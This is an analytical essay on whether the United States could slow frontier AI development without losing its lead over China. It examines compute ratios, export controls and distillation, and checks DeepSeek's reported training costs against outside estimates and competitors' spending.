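For misuse, the reply is that the date is not fixed. The leaders discover efficient methods as well as using them, so slowing them may also slow the fall in costs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* offers some evidence for this. It describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A slowdown that cut the leaders' big experiments would probably delay some such advances, while one that only postponed releases might delay very few. But DeepSeek found some of its best-known methods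 with far fewer chips than the leaders had. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that continued algorithmic progress may limit what governments can achieve by controlling compute.

The disagreement depends on how fast the cost of a given capability would fall if the leaders slowed down. Pacing would shorten the head start if the cost kept falling as fast as it does today, but lengthen it if the fall slowed in step with the frontier. Even today's rate is very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a central estimate of a twentyfold drop in the compute needed over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

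## The view that cheap training changes little because compute still decides the lead

Some people think DeepSeek's low costs were nothing unusual, unlike most of those who cite the company for or against pacing. On this view, training gets cheaper for everyone at about the same rate, so the developer with the most chips stays ahead, and the leaders can slow down without losing their lead if they have far more chips than their rivals.

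### DeepSeek on the trend

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei argued that V3's price was about what people in the field should have expected. To illustrate how capability rises with spending, he supposed that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. More efficient algorithms lower the cost of reaching each level. He said that frontier companies regularly find improvements that make compute about 1.2 times as effective, sometimes find one that makes it twice as effective, and once in a while find one that makes it ten times as effective. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year.

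Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, for "a few $10M's". At the fourfold rate, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. Amodei put V3 about a factor of two behind Sonnet on the curve, meaning that a developer could have matched V3 with half of Sonnet's compute. With a fourfold drop in cost and this further factor of two, it would have been normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as Sonnet.

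The published numbers roughly fit the trend. At $5.6 million, V3 would be on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million, or eight times as much. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper, and DeepSeek was behind the trend. But Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost, the fourfold rate was a guess (independent estimates vary widely), and he was judging a competitor's model when he put V3 a factor of two behind. His calculation shows that DeepSeek's price need not have been a breakthrough, but it does not rule one out. He thought DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older for a good deal less money.

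R1 impressed him less. Companies had only just begun to spend money on reinforcement learning for reasoning, so spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and anyone with a strong pre-trained model could afford that. He expected this period to end quickly as the leaders' spending on reinforcement learning rose towards billions. Kimi K3 counts somewhat against that prediction, since Moonshot, a small company, came close to the best American models 18 months later. But Moonshot had more chips than its size suggests. Parekh relays a report that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that this was vital for training K3.

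Amodei's conclusion was about export controls, not pacing. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought American companies would have the chips and that only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting them too. He also suggested that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems. By September 2026 he was citing this feedback loop as a main reason to slow down. In the sequel two months later, he wanted talks with China on AI safety while the United States kept "holding the line on export controls". The two policies are compatible, but his proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would restrict the process he had once hoped would make the lead last.

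### How many more chips the United States has

Most estimates put total American AI compute at seven to eleven times China's. The writer Dan Wang puts it at about seven times in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites a study's projection of about eleven times if the United States tightens its controls.

The gap in new chips is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Feith, in *AI American Dream*, cites IFP's estimate that American production in 2026 equals 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, which makes the American figure 43 to 111 times as large. China's overall position is better because its companies have also bought, stockpiled, smuggled and rented American chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China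 isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found Chinese hardware closing the gap on a range of measures, but did not expect China to take the lead. According to Anthropic, China is held back because it cannot get the most advanced chip-printing machines or make the fastest kind of memory at scale.

In its paper, Anthropic doubts that efficiency can make up for a shortage of chips. It calls algorithmic improvements "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", because finding better methods takes a lot of compute. Anthropic believes that Chinese labs have stayed close by getting around the export controls and by distilling American models. If the United States stops both, it could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Otherwise, Chinese models could be only a few months behind.

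The paper does not propose a slowdown, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in restraining Chinese competitors. It does make one argument that supports pacing, which is that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to skip safety measures before a release and governments would hesitate to regulate. A lead of 12 to 24 months would also match the "extra year or two" that Amodei later asked for, but without China's cooperation, the United States would have to give up most or all of its lead to get that time.

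### From more chips to room for a slowdown

The blogger Scott Alexander had already estimated how much safety rules would shrink the American lead, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He assumed that America had a tenfold advantage in compute, worth one or two years. The rules then under discussion mostly required companies to publish safety policies and test for dangerous abilities. He guessed that testing might cost $25 million, against at least $25 billion to train GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the real cost to nearly 1% of the cost of training. He added another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits, and concluded that the tenfold advantage would shrink to about 9.8-fold.

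Pacing would set developers back more than that, since its purpose is to slow development. If it delays American models by a year while a rival's costs keep falling fourfold a year, the rival can do four times as much with the same chips. A tenfold American advantage in compute would then be worth only 2.5-fold, and a second year of delay would eliminate it.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States may still be able to slow down meaningfully without losing its lead. Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that labs use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. The United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed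 up in proportion to compute, because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold compute advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both labs have equally capable models. The American lab could therefore slow down considerably before the Chinese lab began to gain on it.

The figure of 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87. It fits a common kind of rule:

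ratio of research speeds = (ratio of compute)ᵃ

Doubling the compute doubles the speed if a = 1, but a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast if a = 0.5. Parrack offers 1.9 only as "something like" the right number, so other values of a are worth trying. The last column below applies if a dangerous level of capability is one year away at full American speed.

| Value of a | American speed (Chinese speed = 1) | Slowdown that makes the speeds equal | Delay to the dangerous level |
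|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 31% | 5 months |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 47% | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 58% | 17 months |

The American lab keeps its lead in every row. This avoids the ceiling described earlier, under which leaders who slow down alone can delay the frontier only by the length of their lead. That ceiling assumes the follower advances as fast as the leaders did before they slowed. A leader that is naturally faster can slow to the follower's pace for as long as it likes without losing its lead. Even the weakest exponent leaves some room to slow down, but five months is well short of what Amodei wants.

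Parrack adds that slowing down might not delay development much in any case. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a release it cancelled over safety concerns, and a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. This is possible, but setbacks at a fast-moving company don't show that a slower one would have avoided them.

Compute left over from research is also useful, because it can run AI for a country's economy and armed forces. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China puts half of its compute into research and the United States matches that amount, China has 0.5 units left and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. If four American labs each had to match China's research compute separately, the ratio would be 14. However, some of the American capacity could run Chinese AI. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers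 full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the data centres behind America's advantage also help Chinese models to spread.

### Ways to lose the advantage

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the decisive issue is whether China has enough chips in one place for one lab to match American capabilities, whatever the national totals. It judged that China had enough to match a leading American training run of about 100,000 chips. But matching one run is easier than matching years of research. If the largest American lab had a quarter of the national total, it would have more than twice as much compute as all of China, and the square-root rule would make it 1.5 times as fast. China would also have to take chips from companies that use them to serve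 customers.

Parrack also objects that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly, which is the most serious danger to the argument. Alexander, drawing on IFP's projections, reported that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much at the usual rate of smuggling, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of a chip called the B30A. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* that the B30A offers half the performance of Nvidia's best chip at half the price, so a buyer could order twice as many. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

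Such a change would erase the American lab's compute lead in Parrack's numbers. If the national ratio eventually fell from nine to two, and the ratio between labs shrank in proportion, the American lab would go from having 3.5 times its Chinese rival's compute to having 0.8 times. Any slowdown would then help China pull ahead.

More recently, the United States has tightened its controls on chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it has since 19 November 2026 required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also restricts chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Parekh reports that Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, and that Nvidia has stopped all sales to China. The rule is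 only weeks old, and the Trump administration could reverse it.

Parrack also considers what happens if the United States accidentally loses its lead. An American lab with more compute could return to full speed. If it were six months behind and 1.9 times as fast as its rival, it would catch up in about seven months. But the 1.9 figure assumes that both labs have equally capable models. If AI does much of the research, the lab with the better model will do better research, and the American lab might need much longer to catch up. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to compound in this way, which makes a lead last longer but also makes a lost lead harder to recover.

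Stealing models would get around export controls. One objection in a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, is that China and several other countries could steal the first extremely capable models almost immediately. One reply is that they would probably lack the chips to run enough copies to compete. Parrack thinks the American lead in models is illusory as long as rivals can steal them overnight, and counts time to improve security as a benefit of pacing.

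### Whether compute explains the lead

If American labs have really been 1.9 times as fast, they have needed only a little over six months for what takes Chinese labs a year. The American lead should then have grown by nearly six months a year, but it does not seem to have. Amodei put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind in January 2025, and Wang put Chinese labs six to nine months behind in November 2026. These are rough estimates by different people, and Parrack's argument applies more strongly now that AI does more of the research. Still, Chinese labs have kept up better than one would expect from their own chips.

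Copying American models probably explains part of this. According to Parekh, DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the gap could widen from 3–6 months to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. Ahmed (2026) also gives nine months as the upper figure in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. So the lead seems to depend on access to American models as well as on chips.

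Falling costs may explain some of the rest, and here cheap training matters even if compute decides who is ahead. A follower with a fixed stock of chips reaches the leader's present capability once costs have fallen enough to make up for its smaller stock:

lag in years = log(ratio of compute) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

If training costs fall fourfold a year, Amodei's rate, a ninefold advantage in compute gives a lead of 19 months, and a 3.5-fold advantage gives 11 months. If costs fall twentyfold a year, MIRI's central estimate, those leads shrink to nine months and five months. The leader stays ahead in both cases, but when costs fall faster, Toner's adaptation buffer is shorter, leaving less time to build defences.

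The compute argument also treats the United States as one developer. A ninefold advantage over China does not help an American company that slows down while an American rival with as many chips keeps going. For American companies to use the room to slow down that Parrack describes, they would have to agree among themselves to do so, or the government would have to require them to slow down.

The argument also gives no reason to slow down. Parrack assumes that pacing is a good idea on safety grounds and asks only whether the United States' lead is large enough to allow it. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to escape human control could accept all of Parrack's numbers and still prefer to go at full speed for a bigger lead.

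## What DeepSeek's reported costs include and leave out

People on every side of the pacing argument cite DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million, which covers only V3's final training run. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), put the cost of the company's servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much. Both figures could be right, because the first is for a single run and the second is for all the machines DeepSeek could use. How many developers could train near-frontier models depends on how much of each cost a newcomer would have to pay.

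### The price of V3's final run

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia designed the H800 to exchange data with other chips more slowly than the H100, though it calculates just as fast. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion fragments of text took 2.664 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the rest of its training took 5,000.

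DeepSeek wrote that the total left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component of a model to see how much it contributes.) The total also leaves out salaries, the work of assembling the text, and the cost of two earlier projects that V3 relied on. DeepSeek had developed and tested much of V3's design in its predecessor, V2, and used an early reasoning model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning.

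The hourly rent is an assumption too. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, uses a range of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At those prices, V3's run would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

### Checking the figure from outside

V3's parameters are public, so outsiders can check whether the chip-hours are plausible. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one fragment of text. The rule of thumb for pre-training gives:

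6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 2.664 million hours of pre-training come to 9.6 billion seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI made the same calculation in January 2025 and put the average at about 23% of the chip's maximum speed. That is an ordinary rate, within the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training on chips of this kind.

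Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek under-reported its chip-hours, though some people suspected it of hiding most of them. If the run had used ten times the reported chip-hours, the chips would have been working at about 2% of their maximum speed, which would be very poor engineering from a team that otherwise looks excellent. Epoch AI thought the real puzzle about the run was "not why it was so cheap but why it was so expensive". *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs to estimate that the run needed 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Its price estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing.

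Outsiders cannot check the amount of text in the same way. Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion fragments reasonable for a model of V3's size, but DeepSeek could have used more. If it used twice as many, the run cost about $11 million. A $100 million run at the same speed would have required about 265 trillion fragments, eight times what DeepSeek reports for V4, a larger model released 16 months later. So the reported cost might be somewhat too low, but it is very unlikely to be too low by a factor of ten or more.

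### Where the savings came from

Most of the saving came from using only a small share of V3's parameters at a time. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 specialised blocks, called experts, and send each fragment of text to only eight of them, plus one more that processes every fragment. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every fragment would have needed 18 times the compute for the same text.

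Other developers' models suggest how much this matters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every fragment, 11 times as many as V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that training Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours, also 11 times as many as V3, and that it performed no better. Apertus, an open model that uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every fragment, was trained on about 15 trillion fragments. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists its training at roughly 6 million chip-hours. That is a little over twice V3's total, for a model with a little under twice as many active parameters. These comparisons are rough because the three developers used different chips.

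DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed, but it makes each calculation less exact, so DeepSeek kept higher precision for the most sensitive steps. In trial runs on smaller models, prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Lambert noted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that the speedup in practice is less than twofold because some numbers stay at 16 bits.

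In a mixture of experts, the experts sit on different chips that must constantly exchange data, which the H800 does slowly. Epoch AI estimated that sending fragments to their experts, in one direction only, could have taken 11 days, and that all such traffic could easily have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided this delay by writing software that let the chips calculate while the data travelled, and by keeping most of the traffic on the faster links between neighbouring chips.

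The methods used in V3 had to be invented and tested before the run. DeepSeek introduced V3's memory-saving way of keeping track of earlier text with V2, and developing it took a team several months and much chip time, according to Patel and colleagues. The $5.6 million excludes that work, though the run would have cost far more without it.

### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek first gave a cost for R1 in September 2025, in a peer-reviewed *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). An expanded version of the original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks the cost down by stage. DeepSeek ran 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a first version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. It ran the same chips for about 80 hours to train R1 itself, and used 5,000 chip-hours to prepare example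 answers. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

CTV News reported that training R1 cost $294,000 and also mentioned Altman's 2023 remark that "foundational model training" had cost OpenAI "much more" than $100 million. The two figures are not comparable, because Altman was talking about building base models and DeepSeek's figure covers only training done after the base model was finished. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the $294,000 comes on top of the cost of V3, which it rounds to $6 million. The final runs that led to R1 cost about $5.9 million in total. DeepSeek also tried its method on a smaller model first, using older chips, and gave no cost for those experiments.

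The figure is believable, though lower than outsiders had expected. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million without knowing how many questions DeepSeek used in each training step, and thought its guess was as likely to be too high as too low. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that the Chinese company MiniMax spent about $530,000 on reinforcement learning for its M1 model, using the same number of H800s for three weeks. Patel and colleagues had expected R1 to need a considerable amount of compute, especially to generate training examples. DeepSeek put the cost of that step at only $10,000, so either Patel and colleagues overestimated it or DeepSeek counted only part of it.

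### What SemiAnalysis counted

Patel and colleagues based their estimate on the number of chips. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800 and the H100. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million. The server cost works out to about $32,000 per chip, close to the $30,000 market price that Lambert used for an H100.

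The estimate has several weaknesses:

- Readers cannot check the number of chips, since Patel and colleagues refer them to SemiAnalysis's own model for the details. Lambert mentions another estimate equivalent to only 20,000 chips of an older type.
- They identified about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Many of the others were probably H20s, which are much slower at training, and DeepSeek was still waiting for some of its orders.
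- High-Flyer used the same chips for trading, and DeepSeek used them to serve customers as well as for research.
- They were "confident" only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, which is a third of the headline figure or a little more.

Even if the SemiAnalysis estimate is exactly right, it implies a price for V3's final run close to the one DeepSeek reported. Suppose the servers last four years and the $944 million covers the same period. Then 50,000 chips cost $2.54 billion in total and provide 1.75 billion chip-hours, or about $1.45 per chip-hour. At that rate, the run would have cost $4.0 million, less than DeepSeek said. If the servers last only three years, the rate is $1.94 and the run would have cost $5.4 million. Both costs would be higher if the chips stood idle part of the time.

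If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, they would provide 438 million chip-hours a year, and V3's final training run would have used 0.6% of that. With 20,000 chips, the share would be 1.6%. In either case, DeepSeek could run many failed experiments before training the model it releases.

A cost figure for only the final training run would leave out the cost of earlier failures. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* cites a Chinese report of a serious training failure in mid-2025, while DeepSeek was adapting its software to Huawei's chips. According to ChinaTalk, the failure probably delayed V4 by months.

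More recent figures suggest that DeepSeek's spending has grown sharply. 黄 (2026), in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $170 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan in the first seven months of 2026. This includes renting servers as well as buying chips. The 2026 figure is about $1.6 billion at the exchange rate in Reuters' *DeepSeek reportedly to raise fresh capital at $74 billion valuation* (2026). It happens to match the SemiAnalysis estimate but covers a different period.

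In those seven months, DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan and a net loss of 715 million. Its recorded costs were therefore about 1.2 billion yuan, so most of the 11 billion presumably went on equipment it will use for years. DeepSeek may soon publish better numbers. It is preparing to list its shares in China and aimed to finish its financial reports by the end of December 2026, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*.

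### How much goes on experiments

The cost of developing V3 lies between the cost of its final training run and the cost of running the whole company. Lambert guessed that the experiments behind V3's pre-training took two to four times as much compute as the final run. At $2 per chip-hour, those experiments would add $11 million to $22 million to the cost of the final run, for a total of $17 million to $28 million.

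DeepSeek's spending on research compute can also be estimated from other companies' accounts. Denain and Wu compared three developers' spending on research compute with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. If DeepSeek divided its compute in similar proportions, a $5.6 million final run would imply $25 million to $58 million of research compute, including the run itself.

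The two methods overlap at about $25 million, but neither is precise, and both leave out salaries and data. Lambert estimated that running DeepSeek for a year, including all its other projects, cost closer to $500 million, but he warned that this figure was very uncertain. The reported infrastructure spending for 2025 is a third of that, though it may leave out chips that High-Flyer had already bought.

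The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai are better evidence than most figures in this debate, because the companies disclosed them to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The share of each total spent on final runs is less certain, because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each run from the model's size and training data. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video generator Hailuo 02, whose final run might have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's total covers only computing services from other companies, so its true spending was probably higher.

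OpenAI's total is weaker evidence. Epoch AI took it from press reports on investor documents from September 2024, so its last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI also had to assume that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. If the true total was $4 billion, final runs took 12% of it instead of 9.6%, and most of the money still went to other work.

### DeepSeek beside its competitors

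DeepSeek has not published the cost of training V4-Pro, the larger version of its newest model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each fragment and trained on 33 trillion fragments, but its account of the training setup gives neither chip-hours nor dollars. The rule of thumb gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, three times V3's total. If V4-Pro trained at V3's speed and each chip-hour cost $2, pre-training would have taken 7.9 million chip-hours and cost about $16 million. The true cost may well be higher, because V4's training was unstable, whereas V3's run never had to go back to an earlier point. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models before combining their abilities into one, which would add to the cost.

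Epoch AI's cost estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is one of the most detailed for an American model. It assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, or 70 times the price of V3's run. Later runs were not necessarily larger, since Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's total spending has kept rising. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, though this includes serving customers.

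*Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100 hours to train. At the rental rate DeepSeek assumed, that comes to $4.2 million, which is less than V3's run cost. OpenAI is still an expensive company to run, so one cheap training run doesn't show that a developer's total costs are low.

In the table below, "development cost" includes only compute, because few of these companies fully report a model's staff and data costs. Each company row covers all the models that company released over roughly a year.

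| Model or company | Final-run cost | Development cost (compute) | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | $5.6 million | Undisclosed; roughly $17–58 million by the two methods above | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, December 2024 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.3 million on top of V3 | Undisclosed | *DeepSeek-R1*, September 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About $16 million for pre-training, estimated from its size and text | Undisclosed | *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 |
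| Llama 3.1 405B | $62 million at $2 per chip-hour | Undisclosed | *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, May 2025 |
| gpt-oss | $4.2 million at $2 per chip-hour | Undisclosed | *Buy versus Build an LLM*, February 2026 |
| GPT-4.5 | About $390 million | Part of OpenAI's total | Epoch AI, estimate for 2024 |
| OpenAI | About $480 million | $5 billion | Denain and Wu, March 2026, for 2024 |
| MiniMax | About $32 million | $141 million | Denain and Wu, March 2026, for late 2024 to late 2025 |
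| Z.ai | About $27 million | $216 million | Denain and Wu, March 2026, for mid-2024 to mid-2025 |

### What a newcomer would have to pay

DeepSeek's training run for V3 was cheap, and no check that outsiders have been able to make has contradicted this. But the programme behind the run was expensive, and someone with $6 million and no experience could not have built V3 because they would not have known which run to do.

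The catch-up argument requires only that developers with far less money than the leaders can come close to the frontier, and the table supports this weaker premise. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on research compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. So a serious follower needs a skilled team and about $100 million or more a year. Far fewer organisations can manage that than could find $6 million, but probably more than the half a dozen companies Walsh had in mind.

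A developer that only repeats what others have done spends less. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works can get the same result for a fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek shared much of what it had learned in its detailed report. Lambert still thought in early 2025 that most developers would have to spend far more than $5.5 million to match V3, because they would need to hire expensive people to solve the same engineering problems again. He expected the cost to fall to about $5.5 million within a few years.

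If followers save money by learning from the leaders, they should use a smaller share of their compute for experiments than the leaders do, and a larger share for final training runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai divided its compute much as OpenAI did. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

A slowdown that only capped the size of individual training runs would have directly affected just a tenth or so of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The company could have continued most of its experiments, including the search for cheaper ways to train. A cap on all research compute, like the one Parrack describes, would cover those experiments too.

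## Whether financial motives distort the cost figures and the calls for pacing

Most people who give cost figures for AI training, or who call for a slowdown, have money at stake. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and spent much of 2026 raising capital. American AI companies are worth more if investors think newcomers can't afford to compete, and Anthropic called for pacing while preparing to go public. A fair test of these suspicions is to ask who gains, how someone with that motive would behave, and what outsiders can verify for themselves.

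### What a motive does to a claim

A statement is evidence only if the speaker would be more likely to make it when it is true:

weight of a statement = chance of making it if true ÷ chance of making it if false

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. A disinterested expert would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The weight of the expert's statement is 90/10, or 9, and hearing it raises the listener's confidence from 50% to 90%. A speaker who profits from the claim might make it 95% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The weight is 95/60, or about 1.6, and confidence rises only to 61%. If the speaker would make the claim either way, the weight is 1 and confidence stays at 50%.

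A motive can therefore make a statement worthless as evidence without making the claim false. A motive matters even less for a figure that others can calculate themselves. Epoch AI's check of V3's training run gives the same answer whoever does the arithmetic, although one input, the amount of training text, comes from DeepSeek.

Motives can also affect which true figure someone publishes. DeepSeek gave the cost of V3's final training run but not its research budget. People who want to play down DeepSeek's achievement can cite the far larger cost of all its servers.

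### The accusations of January 2025

After Nvidia's shares plunged, the hedge-fund manager Bill Ackman asked on X how likely it was that DeepSeek's hedge-fund affiliate had made a fortune from short-dated bets against Nvidia and power companies. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, called the $5 million figure "bogus" and said a Chinese hedge fund was pushing it to discourage investment in American startups, profit from its own bets against companies like Nvidia, and hide its evasion of sanctions. Neal Khosla, who runs the health company Curai, blamed the Chinese state and said DeepSeek was faking low costs to justify low prices, which would make American AI unprofitable.

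None of these posts included trading records or any other evidence. Two of the accusers also had ties to OpenAI, a competitor. Anduril had announced a partnership with the company the month before, and Khosla's father was an early investor in it.

The hedge fund High-Flyer could have profited from Nvidia's fall, and it would have made as much money whether DeepSeek's cost figure was true or false. A true figure would also have been safer to trade on, because checking would not disprove it. Evidence of such trades would raise serious questions about High-Flyer's conduct, but it would not show that V3 cost more than DeepSeek reported.

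The timing doesn't fit well with a careful plan to bet against Nvidia. DeepSeek published the figure in late December, in a technical report that few investors read, and Nvidia's shares rose to a record in early January. A short-dated bet against the company, placed when the report came out, would have been losing money by then. High-Flyer could have waited until R1 began to attract attention, so the timing doesn't rule out the accusation, but brokers' records could settle it.

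Khosla's accusation is easier to test, because it implies that DeepSeek sells its models below cost. Anyone can download the models, run them and measure how much text a server produces in an hour. According to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that its prices recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, and that other companies hosting the same models cannot match its costs. A rival host's higher price would therefore not prove that DeepSeek was subsidising its customers, since DeepSeek might run the models more efficiently. Detailed financial accounts would help to distinguish subsidy from efficiency.

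### What Liang told investors

More recently, some have suspected that a reputation for low costs helps DeepSeek raise money. In June 2026 it took its first outside investment, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan, and the internet company Tencent put in about 10 billion.

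In July someone leaked a transcript of a nearly four-hour meeting Liang held with investors in May. Liang was frustrated and told backers to hold off on a second round that would have valued the company at about 480 billion yuan before the new money, according to Stanciuc's *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The talks had resumed by early August, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026).

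The second round was much larger than DeepSeek had first planned. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* put the company's value after the round at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) on 20 November. DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it raised, but earlier reports put the amount at about 105.5 billion yuan. According to registration records, DeepSeek's registered capital rose from about 16.5 million to 19.9 million yuan, so the new investors hold about 17% of the company. If they paid the reported 105.5 billion yuan for that stake, the whole company is worth about 620 billion yuan, which is consistent with the published valuation.

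In the transcript, Liang seems to stress DeepSeek's need for resources rather than promote cheap training. 界面新闻 quotes him as saying, in translation, "Talent is not the bottleneck; resources are the biggest bottleneck." He thought that Chinese and American researchers were about equally able, and that any gap in skill came from China's shortage of compute, which gives its researchers fewer chances to experiment. 李 and 温 report him saying that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the largest in the world even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. He believed that such a model uses about 800 billion parameters at a time, compared with tens of billions for the largest Chinese models. Training one would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting research.

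The transcript is probably genuine. An institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed it to 李 and 温, though Feng (2026) noted in *Low profile, high AI ambition* that DeepSeek did not. Accounts of the details vary. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that Liang put China six to 18 months behind the US, while 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months.

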